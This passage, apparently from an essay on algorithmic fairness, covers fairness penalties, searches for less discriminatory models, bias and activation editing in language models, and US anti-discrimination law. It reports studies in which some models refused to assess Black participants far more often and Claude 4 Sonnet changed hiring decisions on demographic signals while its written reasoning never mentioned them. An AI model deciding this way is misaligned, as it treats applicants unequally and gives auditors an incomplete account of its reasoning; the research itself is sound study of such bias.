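*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) points out that such a model closes the gap by favouring applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A measure adopted to help women therefore puts a woman who wants to enter machine learning at a disadvantage. Developers also have a bad incentive to add variables that reveal sex, even ones unrelated to merit, because, as Lipton and colleagues note,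 these make the method work better.

### Rebuilding a "fair" network from a part that predicts sex

If the other variables reveal the attribute almost perfectly, the model can infer each person's group, as Lipton and colleagues had warned. It then no longer reorders people by hair length or subfield. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether neural networks infer group membership this way.

They used photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". For each of 72 pairs of labels, they trained networks to predict one label, using a penalty to equalise the rate of positive predictions between people with and without the other, protected label. They tried 12 strengths of penalty. They then froze each network and tested how well a simple classifier could recover the protected label from its last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended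 to make the protected label easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict "attractive", the accuracy of recovering sex rose by more than 8 points, to 98%. The penalty was meant to make the predictions independent of sex, but it made the networks encode sex more clearly.

Lohaus and colleagues next built a network that uses sex openly. It has two outputs on top of the same internal layers: f(x), which predicts the task, and g(x), which predicts sex. They combined them as

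F(x) = f(x) + a₁ · g(x) + a₂.

The middle term raises the scores of people whom the network classifies as one sex, much as a lower threshold would. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same internal values, so they combine into one output. The finished network therefore has the same form as an ordinary one and needs no sex label to make a decision. By choosing a₁ and a₂, the researchers could copy the decisions of the penalised networks. The copies matched the originals about as closely as two penalised networks match each other when training starts from different random numbers.

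The copy makes it possible to change only the predicted sex. In the networks with the smallest gaps, this changed the decision for up to 30% of people. Retraining with different random numbers changed the decision for only about 7%, so chance does not explain the larger effect.

The result is strongest for photographs, which reveal sex far more reliably than most loan files do. Where the penalty narrowed the gap only slightly, as in one test with "smiling", Lohaus and colleagues could not tell whether the network was treating the sexes differently. They also did not test methods that try to erase the attribute from a network's internal activity. They argue that the behaviour they did find amounts to disparate treatment under US law, but that is a separate question. Still, a developer can't assume that a model ignores sex just because nobody enters it when the model is used.

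### Searching among equally accurate models

The remaining approach keeps the attribute out of training. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, start from model multiplicity, which means that most prediction problems have many models that are about equally accurate but can differ in how they treat groups. A developer can therefore search for a less discriminatory model among those blind to the attribute, by varying their settings, their input variables or the random numbers used in training. Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one almost always exists, and they want US law to make firms look for it.

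The lender in the example has almost nothing to search through, because with only the employment record as an input, the sole way to narrow the gap is to treat short and long records more alike. It would need more variables first. How much a search can find in general depends partly on how far the groups' true outcomes differ. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out the limit. They score a model by its utility, U = TPR − c · FPR, where TPR is the share of good borrowers it approves, FPR is the share of bad borrowers it approves, and c is the relative cost of the second. A rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists in principle whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

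U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, c · n₂/n₋) · (B₁ − B₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and B₁ and B₂ are the groups' repayment rates, where B₁ is the higher rate.

In the variation where 90 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women repay, with c set to 1, a perfect model would approve 90 men and 70 women. Turning away 20 good male borrowers would equalise the numbers but lose 20 of the 160 good loans, so U* is 0.875. The blind model that approves only long records has a utility of 0.125, far below this limit. With the example's usual numbers, men and women repay equally often, so there is no limit. A lender that blames its gap on an unavoidable trade-off with accuracy will therefore usually be wrong as a matter of arithmetic. However, Laufer and colleagues stress that a rule can exist in theory without any reasonable model producing it.

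They also tried a simple search, which trained 100 models on different random samples of the same data and picked the one with the smallest gap in positive predictions between groups. On a US income data set, this narrowed the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about 1 point for random forests, a method that combines many trees. The random forests also became slightly better predictors, while logistic regression lost some utility. On a smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no reliable difference.

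A random search may miss a better model. Gillis and colleagues solved this problem for linear models, which add up weighted variables. Their method in effect checks every possible set of weights, and either returns the least discriminatory model or proves that no linear model improves on the lender's. The alternative must do at least as well as the lender's model on both wrongly refused borrowers and wrongly approved ones. Testing accuracy alone would not be enough, because a default costs the lender in the example far more than a lost good loan, so a model could make the same number of mistakes and still lose much more money.

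For more complex models, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a developer may stop searching once the expected benefit of training one more model falls below its cost. A new model can't narrow the gap by more than the gap that remains. So if the best model so far has a gap of 10 points, and the next has at most a 2% chance of beating it, the expected gain is at most 0.2 points. Their procedure calculates this upper bound after each model, and a firm could show the result to a court.

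In the researchers' tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the group gap often varied by about 20% between models, while accuracy varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional model brought a gain of only hundredths of a percent. But the researchers trained on samples of 3,000 people, and they expect less variation with the much larger datasets that real lenders hold.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) extends the search for less discriminatory algorithms across different types of model, using mortgage data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test of the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists, for cases where outcomes are known only for some people, such as those who received a loan. Such a test can show that an alternative exists, but if it doesn't find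 one, there may have been too little data.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US finance. Lenders mostly used a cruder method, removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. In the lending example, that would mean dropping the employment record, predicting 84% for everyone and approving all 200 applicants, with the same $1,200 as before. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance, and one interviewee complained of modellers who treated a difference of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful.

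One lender lets its modellers check a model's group gap automatically but limits how often. A lawyer there explained that someone who ran the check 150 times could work back to the demographic information. The limit is sensible because choosing between finished models clearly differs from training on the attribute only if the models were produced independently. Once each result guides the design of the next model, the group data affect the model much as a penalty would. Hays and colleagues' guarantee also covers only models that do not depend on earlier results.

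### When the gap returns in live use

All these methods narrow a gap in data that the developer already has, but future applicants may be different. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd rule that approves everyone who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new data, but it is useless. Even a developer who searches in good faith picks the best model partly by luck. In a test by Laufer and colleagues with random forests, the model that looked best out of 100 was still the best on fresh data only 37% of the time.

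In 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. The city had left out characteristics such as gender and nationality, but in tests the model still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in further tests.

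When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, a gap reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding the applications that needed it. The city gave up the project. Reweighting had balanced the model's mistakes on past investigations, but this didn't guarantee the same balance among new applicants. Officials discovered the reversal because they were still measuring errors by nationality and gender during the pilot.

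## Awareness of race and gender inside language models

The models in the lending example take a table as input, so the lender can leave out sex by deleting a column. Sex is harder to remove from the text a language model reads. Suppose the lender asks applicants to explain their employment history in a short letter and has a language model assess it. One applicant signs as Maria, another mentions maternity leave, and a third says she once captained a women's football team. The lender can strip out names and pronouns, but the model may still infer sex from other details.

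Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised résumés, membership of a college's alumni technology network, and varied only the college. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. A college's name also indicates its region and prestige, but an edit to the models that targeted race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race accounted for much of it. Dialect can reveal race too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports bias against tweets in African American English compared with tweets of the same meaning in standard American English.

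### Reading and editing a model's internal activity

A language model splits text into words or parts of words and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called an activation. It revises these lists in a series of steps, called layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers. The layers add information from the preceding text, so the activation for "black" comes to differ between a sentence about paint and a sentence about voters.

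Researchers use activation patching to find out what an activation represents. They copy it from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. They can also steer the model's output in a chosen direction by replacing activations during a run or adding a fixed list of numbers to them.

Fine-tuning changes the model permanently through further training. A cheap form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights W alone and trains only a small correction:

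W′ = W + BA.

B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but the smallest possible correction has only 8,000 numbers to train.

### When a model treats "black" as a colour

Sun and colleagues used all of these methods to study alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. They wrote 9,232 prompts in two matched forms. The explicit prompts test how far the model agrees with statements such as that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, the model has to pair the words itself. Other prompts use words for guilt and innocence, or good and bad traits. An unbiased model would reject the explicit statements, scoring 0%, and pair the words at random, scoring 50%.

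| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

After alignment, the model rejected the stereotype as a statement but was more likely to reproduce it when pairing words. The effect depended on the words "black" and "white". When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's implicit score was 38.5%, a tilt against the stereotype. When they marked the two words as colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as with no hint. The aligned model seemed to interpret "black" and "white" as colours unless the context clearly concerned race.

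They checked this by patching the 8-billion-parameter model. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question asking whether a blank referred to race or colour. They then subtracted the rise in the probability of "race" from the rise in the probability of "color", so a positive score means that the activation represents colour more than race. The aligned model scored 0.188 for the ambiguous words, 0.189 for words marked as colours and −0.345 for names, while the unaligned model stayed close to zero for all three. The aligned model could therefore represent race, as it did for names, but it represented the ambiguous words more as colours.

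If this failure causes the bias, making the model represent race should reduce it. Sun and colleagues replaced the activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", and implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The edit worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18. They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 431 examples that used the words ambiguously and had answers about race, and implicit bias fell to 42.4%, slightly past neutral.

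Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers gave 42.3%, and fine-tuning only the last 12 gave 58.7%. Sun and colleagues count the lower figure as the better result, but both are about equally far from 50%. A stronger reason to prefer the early layers is that the model keeps following instructions. It failed to give a clear answer in 0.7% of cases before fine-tuning, 3.7% after early-layer fine-tuning, 17.4% after late-layer fine-tuning and 16.8% after fine-tuning every layer. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% with the early layers and to 0.5% with all of them, though failures to answer may account for part of these drops.

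The starting figure of 61.1% weakens Sun and colleagues' suggestion that recognising race activates safeguards added by alignment. They ran the patching and the interventions on the smaller model, which endorsed most of the explicit stereotypes even after alignment. The contrast they wanted to explain was clearest in the larger model, so the evidence about its safeguards is indirect.

Sun and colleagues also tested only one ambiguous pair of words in one family of models, and they never asked the models to make a decision about a person. They count pairing "black" with "guilty" as biased even if "black" refers to the colour, because a reader could take it as racial. A loan application is more likely to reveal race through a name, and in the tests with names, the larger model showed no implicit bias against Black people.

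*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters with indirect cues to people's identity. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest bias score, 0.39, while the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 0.23, so larger models are not reliably less biased.

### Removing the difference between groups

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop race and gender from affecting language models' hiring decisions. They told models not to discriminate and gave them résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender. The instructions worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates in every model that showed them, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.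 Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signals changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They took the average activation for prompts about white people and the average for prompts about Black people, and used the difference, after some rescaling, as a direction u that represents race. For any activation v, the product ⟨v, u⟩ gives its position along that direction. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint b between the two groups:

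v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u.

If the groups' average positions were 2 and 6, every applicant would end up at 4. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every word. All gaps in interview rates, including those caused by college names, fell below 2.5 points, and most fell below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

In the lending example, this edit would work much like averaging out sex. If the model's predictions rose linearly along the direction for sex, everyone with a short record would again get 70%, and the lender would still refuse all the women in that group.

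The two studies edit different things, although their advice appears opposite because Sun and colleagues add race to the model's activations and Karvonen and Marks remove it. Sun and colleagues make the model represent "black" and "white" as words about race, but leave the difference between the two words in place. Karvonen and Marks remove the difference between Black and white applicants, and say that their method does not necessarily erase the concept of race. A model could detect that a text concerns race and still give the same answer for both groups. The tasks also differ, because a résumé with a typical name leaves little doubt about what the model should detect. Neither team tried the other's edit on its own task, so whether the two edits work together is an open question.

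Removing race from a model still requires information about race. Karvonen and Marks needed prompts sorted by race and gender to calculate the direction, but they used invented scenarios, so they did not need any real applicant's data. Other erasure methods depend on real text with uncertain labels. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses dialect as a stand-in for race in its tests on tweets. It also warns that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection.

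In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) debias language models without sorting examples by group. They ask a model 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. The questions mention race, gender and religion but no particular group. They then find the individual units in the network that contribute most to the right answers and amplify them while the model is in use. Across three small models, this method had the best average rank among eight debiasing methods on tests of stereotypes, but it somewhat reduced general reasoning ability. The main tests concern stereotyped sentences and answers, so they do not show whether the method would equalise decisions about loan applicants.

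### Alignment and hiring decisions

Sun and colleagues found that alignment made a model overlook race in ambiguous words. Alignment can have the opposite effect when a candidate's profile states race. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. Aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the ten models compared before and after alignment, alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large.

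Those multiples partly reflect how little the unaligned models distinguished between candidates. Alignment also made the weights on qualifications roughly three to four and a half times as large. Race and sex therefore gained some influence relative to qualifications, and disability lost some. In Olmo 3, one of the models, alignment shifted the internal representations of women and Black candidates towards hiring by the final layer, and that of disabled candidates slightly against it.

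The direction of bias has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a résumé audit of 14 models, OpenAI's models favoured white candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. The direction can also depend on the wording of the task. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in job adverts led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to favour white candidates. But Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from one company's description and found gaps of similar size. A fixed correction in favour of one group may therefore worsen the bias in a new model or with a new advert. Moving everyone to a midpoint avoids this particular risk.

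### Telling a model to ignore race

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to disregard race and sex, but this does not make it answer as if it had never seen them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers under such instructions with their answers when the prompt left out race and gender. The instructions mostly reduced the gaps between groups, but they moved the answers further from those given without the information. A lender relying on such instructions might treat men and women more equally while changing its standard for everyone.

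A model can also ignore the person along with the attribute. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model does not know this and has to estimate the participant's reliability. An answer of 0.5 means the model considers the report uninformative.

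GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, answered exactly 0.5 for 46% of participants whom the prompt described as Black and 9% of those it described as white. When it did assess them, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. Averaged over all cases, however, Black participants received

0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69,

and white participants received about 0.78. An audit that dropped the refusals would conclude that the model slightly favoured Black participants.

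Among the other models, Claude Opus 5 never declined to assess anyone, and GPT-5.6 Terra declined white participants more often than Black ones. Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant made it decline between 63% and 93% of every group, including participants with no description. Feedback worked better than this instruction. When Arnold and colleagues scored the models' trust over twelve rounds and revealed whether each report was true, the racial gap fell below 0.02 in four of five set-ups.

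This kind of refusal could hurt the women with short records in the lending example, because a model that ignores a letter for mentioning maternity leave may lose the explanation that shows they are good borrowers. But more awareness can also increase bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that bias against African American English grew when models were told which dialect a tweet was in.

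### Knowing when a difference matters

The correct answer to some questions depends on group membership. A synagogue looking for an executive director may restrict its search to Jews, and a US employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that a model could pass 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

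They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of each set the groups call for different answers, and in the other half they do not. Let A be the number of questions in the first half that the model answers correctly, and W the number in the second half where it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000 and contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever the groups really differ, scores 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness.

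GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these tests of difference awareness and contextual awareness. Among the ten models tested, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Standard debiasing prompts reduced difference awareness in nearly every case. Some questions depend on contested values, such as whether there should be greater efforts to recruit Black management analysts. Wang, Phan and colleagues advise users to choose the question sets whose values they accept.

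Later work has improved models' scores more than their judgement of when a group difference matters. *DART* (2026) raised accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8% through further training, but found that these gains could bring more harmful explanations, which then needed a separate fix. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether a group difference mattered before answering. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons. But in every question set, Llama 3 8B answered that a difference mattered for at least 98.9% of the questions, when the correct share was 50%. On two of the four sets, giving models deliberately wrong answers to the first step barely changed their scores.

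These results are a reason not to delete race from a model for every purpose. A bank may want a model that never lets race affect a loan decision but can still answer a compliance officer's question about racial discrimination. The bank could apply an edit like Karvonen and Marks's only when the model makes loan decisions.

### Recognising race and acting on it

The law's restrictions on "using" race could mean several things when applied to a model's internal representation of race. In one useful test case, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names.

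Inside the model, the average difference between the two versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a peak just before the last. The researchers took 32 approved applications with white names and steered their activations towards those of Black names. Doing this in some middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Steering refused applications towards approval had little effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, by contrast, steering was most effective on applications with Black names.

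Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should test a model's internal activity as well as its decisions. Their experiment shows that race can affect the decision when the model is steered strongly. They added up to 40 times the average difference in internal activity between names from different racial groups. Steering with differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, but those differences were also smaller.

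In a narrow sense, a model uses race if changing only the signal of race changes its decision in normal operation. By that test, the models in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring scenarios used race. Gemma is a closer case. It decided differently in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. The group results are balanced, but the name mattered for those 22 applications, though Gemma might also have decided some borderline cases differently for two white names. If it were enough that someone could detect race in a model's activations, almost any model that reads names would be using race, as would a loan officer who reads a name. If it were enough that race could change a decision after someone tampered with the model, Gemma would be using race despite its nearly equal approval rates.

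Deliberate edits are harder to classify. Karvonen and Marks's edited model calculates where each applicant falls along the direction for race, then moves everyone to the same point to cancel the effect of race. Lohaus and colleagues' network also infers group membership, but uses it to raise the scores of one sex. Both calculate something close to a protected attribute for each person, so a rule against any processing of protected attributes would cover both. A rule against treating people differently because of those attributes would more naturally cover only the second system. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue that the recent turn in US law towards ignoring group differences does not necessarily prohibit difference-aware algorithms, and that such policies generally do not apply to generative models. The second argument is of little help to a lender that has a language model approve loans,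 because the lender is using the model to make decisions about people.

A developer can easily test whether a name changes a decision by inventing applicants, without data on any real person's race or sex. But the blind model in the lending example would pass every such test while refusing loans to 48 women who would have repaid them, so the lender also needs data on real borrowers.

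## US law on treating people differently by race or sex

US law has no single rule on using a protected attribute, and much depends on who makes the decision and which attribute they use. A private lender would break federal law by using the aware model in the lending example, which refuses a man and accepts a woman with identical employment records. But in 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score that takes a defendant's sex as an input. Judges also treat sorting individuals by race very differently from considering race when choosing criteria that apply to everyone.

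### Public bodies and the Constitution

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds states, cities and public schools, and courts hold the federal government to the same standard under the Fifth Amendment. Neither amendment binds private companies. When a public body sorts people by race, judges apply "strict scrutiny", which means the body must have a compelling reason and may use race no more than that reason requires.

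The government can justify treating people differently by race for only a few reasons. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about voting districts, the U.S. Supreme Court majority found only two in the Court's earlier decisions: preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. The majority added compliance with the Voting Rights Act, but read that Act narrowly. Remedying the effects of discrimination in society at large does not qualify. A public agency that wanted to raise Black applicants' scores would therefore need to identify particular unlawful discrimination and have strong evidence that its remedy was necessary. Showing that its training data reflect an unequal society would not be enough.

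Judges are less strict about sex than about race, but they still expect more than a statistical difference. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state had shown that police arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving and 0.18% of women. With an elevenfold difference, a model trained to predict arrests would probably give sex some weight. The Court considered sex far too weak a predictor of drunk driving, since 98% of the young men had not been arrested.

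### Employers, lenders and landlords

Congress extended the duty to private decision-makers by statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 workers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 governs the sale, rental and financing of homes, and now also protects disabled people and families with children. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to all lenders and also covers marital status, age and income from public assistance. Mortgage lenders must comply with both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

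Under these statutes, the accuracy of a generalization about race or sex does not excuse using it to make decisions about individuals. Women live longer than men on average, so the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than its male employees. The life expectancy figures were undisputed, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court found a violation of Title VII because the statute protects individuals, and many individual women would not outlive the average man. The men with short records in the lending example could make the same complaint. Their group's 60% repayment rate is accurate, but it does not justify turning down the 12 who would have repaid.

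Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, explicitly forbids lenders to consider an applicant's race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. It also forbids them to assume from general statistics that a woman will have children and lose income. The ban on considering sex also stops a lender from judging a woman's short employment record more leniently than a man's.

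A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age, unlike race or sex, provided that it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. The Act also permits special-purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, although in November 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to stop for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies.

### Adjusting test scores

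Employment law has a rule that closely fits group thresholds, although it was written for test scores. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, reported aptitude test results as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group, so the same raw score could earn a Black applicant a higher percentile than a white one. Congress ended this practice, known as race-norming, in 1991 by adding section 703(l) to Title VII. Employers may not "adjust the scores of" candidates, "use different cutoff scores for" them or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

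Suppose the lender in the example were hiring staff, with the same figures for how many people would do the job well. Section 703(l) would bar it from setting a lower cutoff for women to equalise men's and women's chances. The aware model would probably violate the section too, because it scores a man at 60% and a woman with an identical record at 80%. The section has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate.

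The statute does not define "employment related tests", so lawyers can argue about whether a model that ranks résumés is one. Reweighting and fairness penalties produce a single scoring rule for everybody and do not change anyone's score after the test. Legal scholars disagree about whether using data on race or sex to build such a rule still alters results "on the basis of" those attributes.

Two appeals courts have considered scoring rules that were the same for everyone but affected racial groups differently. In 1994, Nassau County in New York, which had agreed to reduce the racial effect of its police entrance exam, gave about 25,000 candidates a 25-section test. Its advisers then compared combinations of sections and counted only nine, which kept the exam useful for predicting performance and reduced the harm to Black candidates. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New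 York and two neighbouring states, upheld this scoring in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) because the county had scored all candidates the same way and the judges did not regard a wish to reduce harm to one group as an intention to harm another.

The Seventh Circuit was more suspicious of motive in a 2001 case about Chicago's fire department, which treated exam scores within a narrow band as ties. The court allowed this as a sensible way to ignore meaningless differences, but Judge Richard Posner wrote that grouping scores to make lower Black scores look higher would be forbidden race-norming. A fairness penalty can have much the same effect as a very wide band, and the developer adds it to narrow a gap between groups.

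### Ricci and the moment of choice

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, tested 118 firefighters for promotion. On the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the racial gap. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

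In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam. The Court held that the city had rejected the results because of the candidates' race, which is disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Besides a large racial gap in pass rates, New Haven needed strong evidence either that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap.

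The majority treated designing a test differently from discarding its results. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to candidates of every race. An employer that screened applicants with a model, then rescored them with another because it disliked the racial results, would be in much the same position as New Haven. It would face less legal risk if it compared several models on past data and chose one before anybody applied.

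The line between designing a test and undoing its results is harder to draw with software. The New Haven firefighters had studied for months for a particular exam, and the Court gave weight to their expectation that the results would count. Applicants scored by a model usually know nothing about it, and a company may retrain it every few weeks. Replacing the model before the next round of hiring seems like a design choice, but if rejected applicants stay in the pool, it may also undo earlier results. The Court did not address that situation in *Ricci*. Its evidence standard could still help a careful developer, because a documented search that finds an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups is evidence of the kind of alternative that New Haven could not show.

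### Affirmative action by employers

Two older decisions allow employers to favour an underrepresented group openly. In 1974 fewer than 2% of the skilled craft workers at Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, were Black, although Black people made up 39% of the local workforce. Kaiser and its union reserved half the places in a training scheme for Black employees until the Black share of craft workers was about equal to that of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued under Title VII. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the scheme because it was temporary, opened jobs that had long been closed to Black workers, and did not lead to any white worker losing their job. The majority also pointed out that Congress wrote that Title VII does not "require" racial preferences to correct an imbalance,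 without adding that it forbids them.

In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to sex. Santa Clara County, California, had no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs. It promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 in his interview to her 73. The Court allowed the county to count her sex as one factor among several because the imbalance was obvious and the county had set no quota.

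*Weber* and *Johnson* still bind lower courts, but their legal basis has weakened. The *Weber* majority relied on the spirit of Title VII, whereas today's majority usually follows a statute's text, and Title VII's text forbids discrimination against any individual. In *Johnson*, the plaintiff sued a public employer but brought no constitutional claim, as someone in his position surely would now. In 2025 the Court also held unanimously, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, that plaintiffs from majority groups need no more evidence than anyone else.

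Even if the two cases remain good law, they offer little support for preferences in software. The 1991 Act preserves affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law", but section 703(l) specifically forbids changing test scores. An employer with a valid plan might weigh a candidate's sex alongside the model's score, as the county did with Joyce, but building the preference into the score is much riskier.

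### Harvard and Loomis

Harvard and the University of North Carolina considered race as one factor in admissions. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled both programmes unlawful. The majority found the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, too vague for judges to measure. It also held that when places are limited, favouring applicants of some races disadvantages the others. The decision bars Kleinberg and colleagues' rule for college admissions, which uses race-based estimates and thresholds.

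Harvard is private, but it accepts federal money, so it must obey Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which the Court applies in the same way as the Constitution. The judgment did not concern employers or lenders. But Justice Neil Gorsuch stressed in a separate opinion that Title VII, which covers employment, forbids discrimination in nearly the same words as Title VI, so plaintiffs in employment cases can argue that the same reasoning applies to them.

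The majority allowed universities to credit what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as the credit is for courage or determination and not for race itself. A human reader can try to make that distinction, but a university that had a language model score the essays would have trouble proving that the model had made it. Comparing the model's scores for two essays that differ only in the writer's race would be a useful test, but many essays about discrimination make no sense once the race is changed.

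The majority also quoted an old maxim that people may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026) rely on that maxim to attack neutral criteria that officials choose for their racial effect. The 2023 case did not involve such criteria, so it does not settle how far the maxim reaches.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consult COMPAS, a commercial program that takes sex into account when estimating the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting, argued that this use of sex violated his right to due process. COMPAS's maker keeps its method secret, and the two sides disagreed about how it uses sex. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a score that ignored sex would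 misjudge both. It also found nothing to show that the judge had relied on sex in the sentence.

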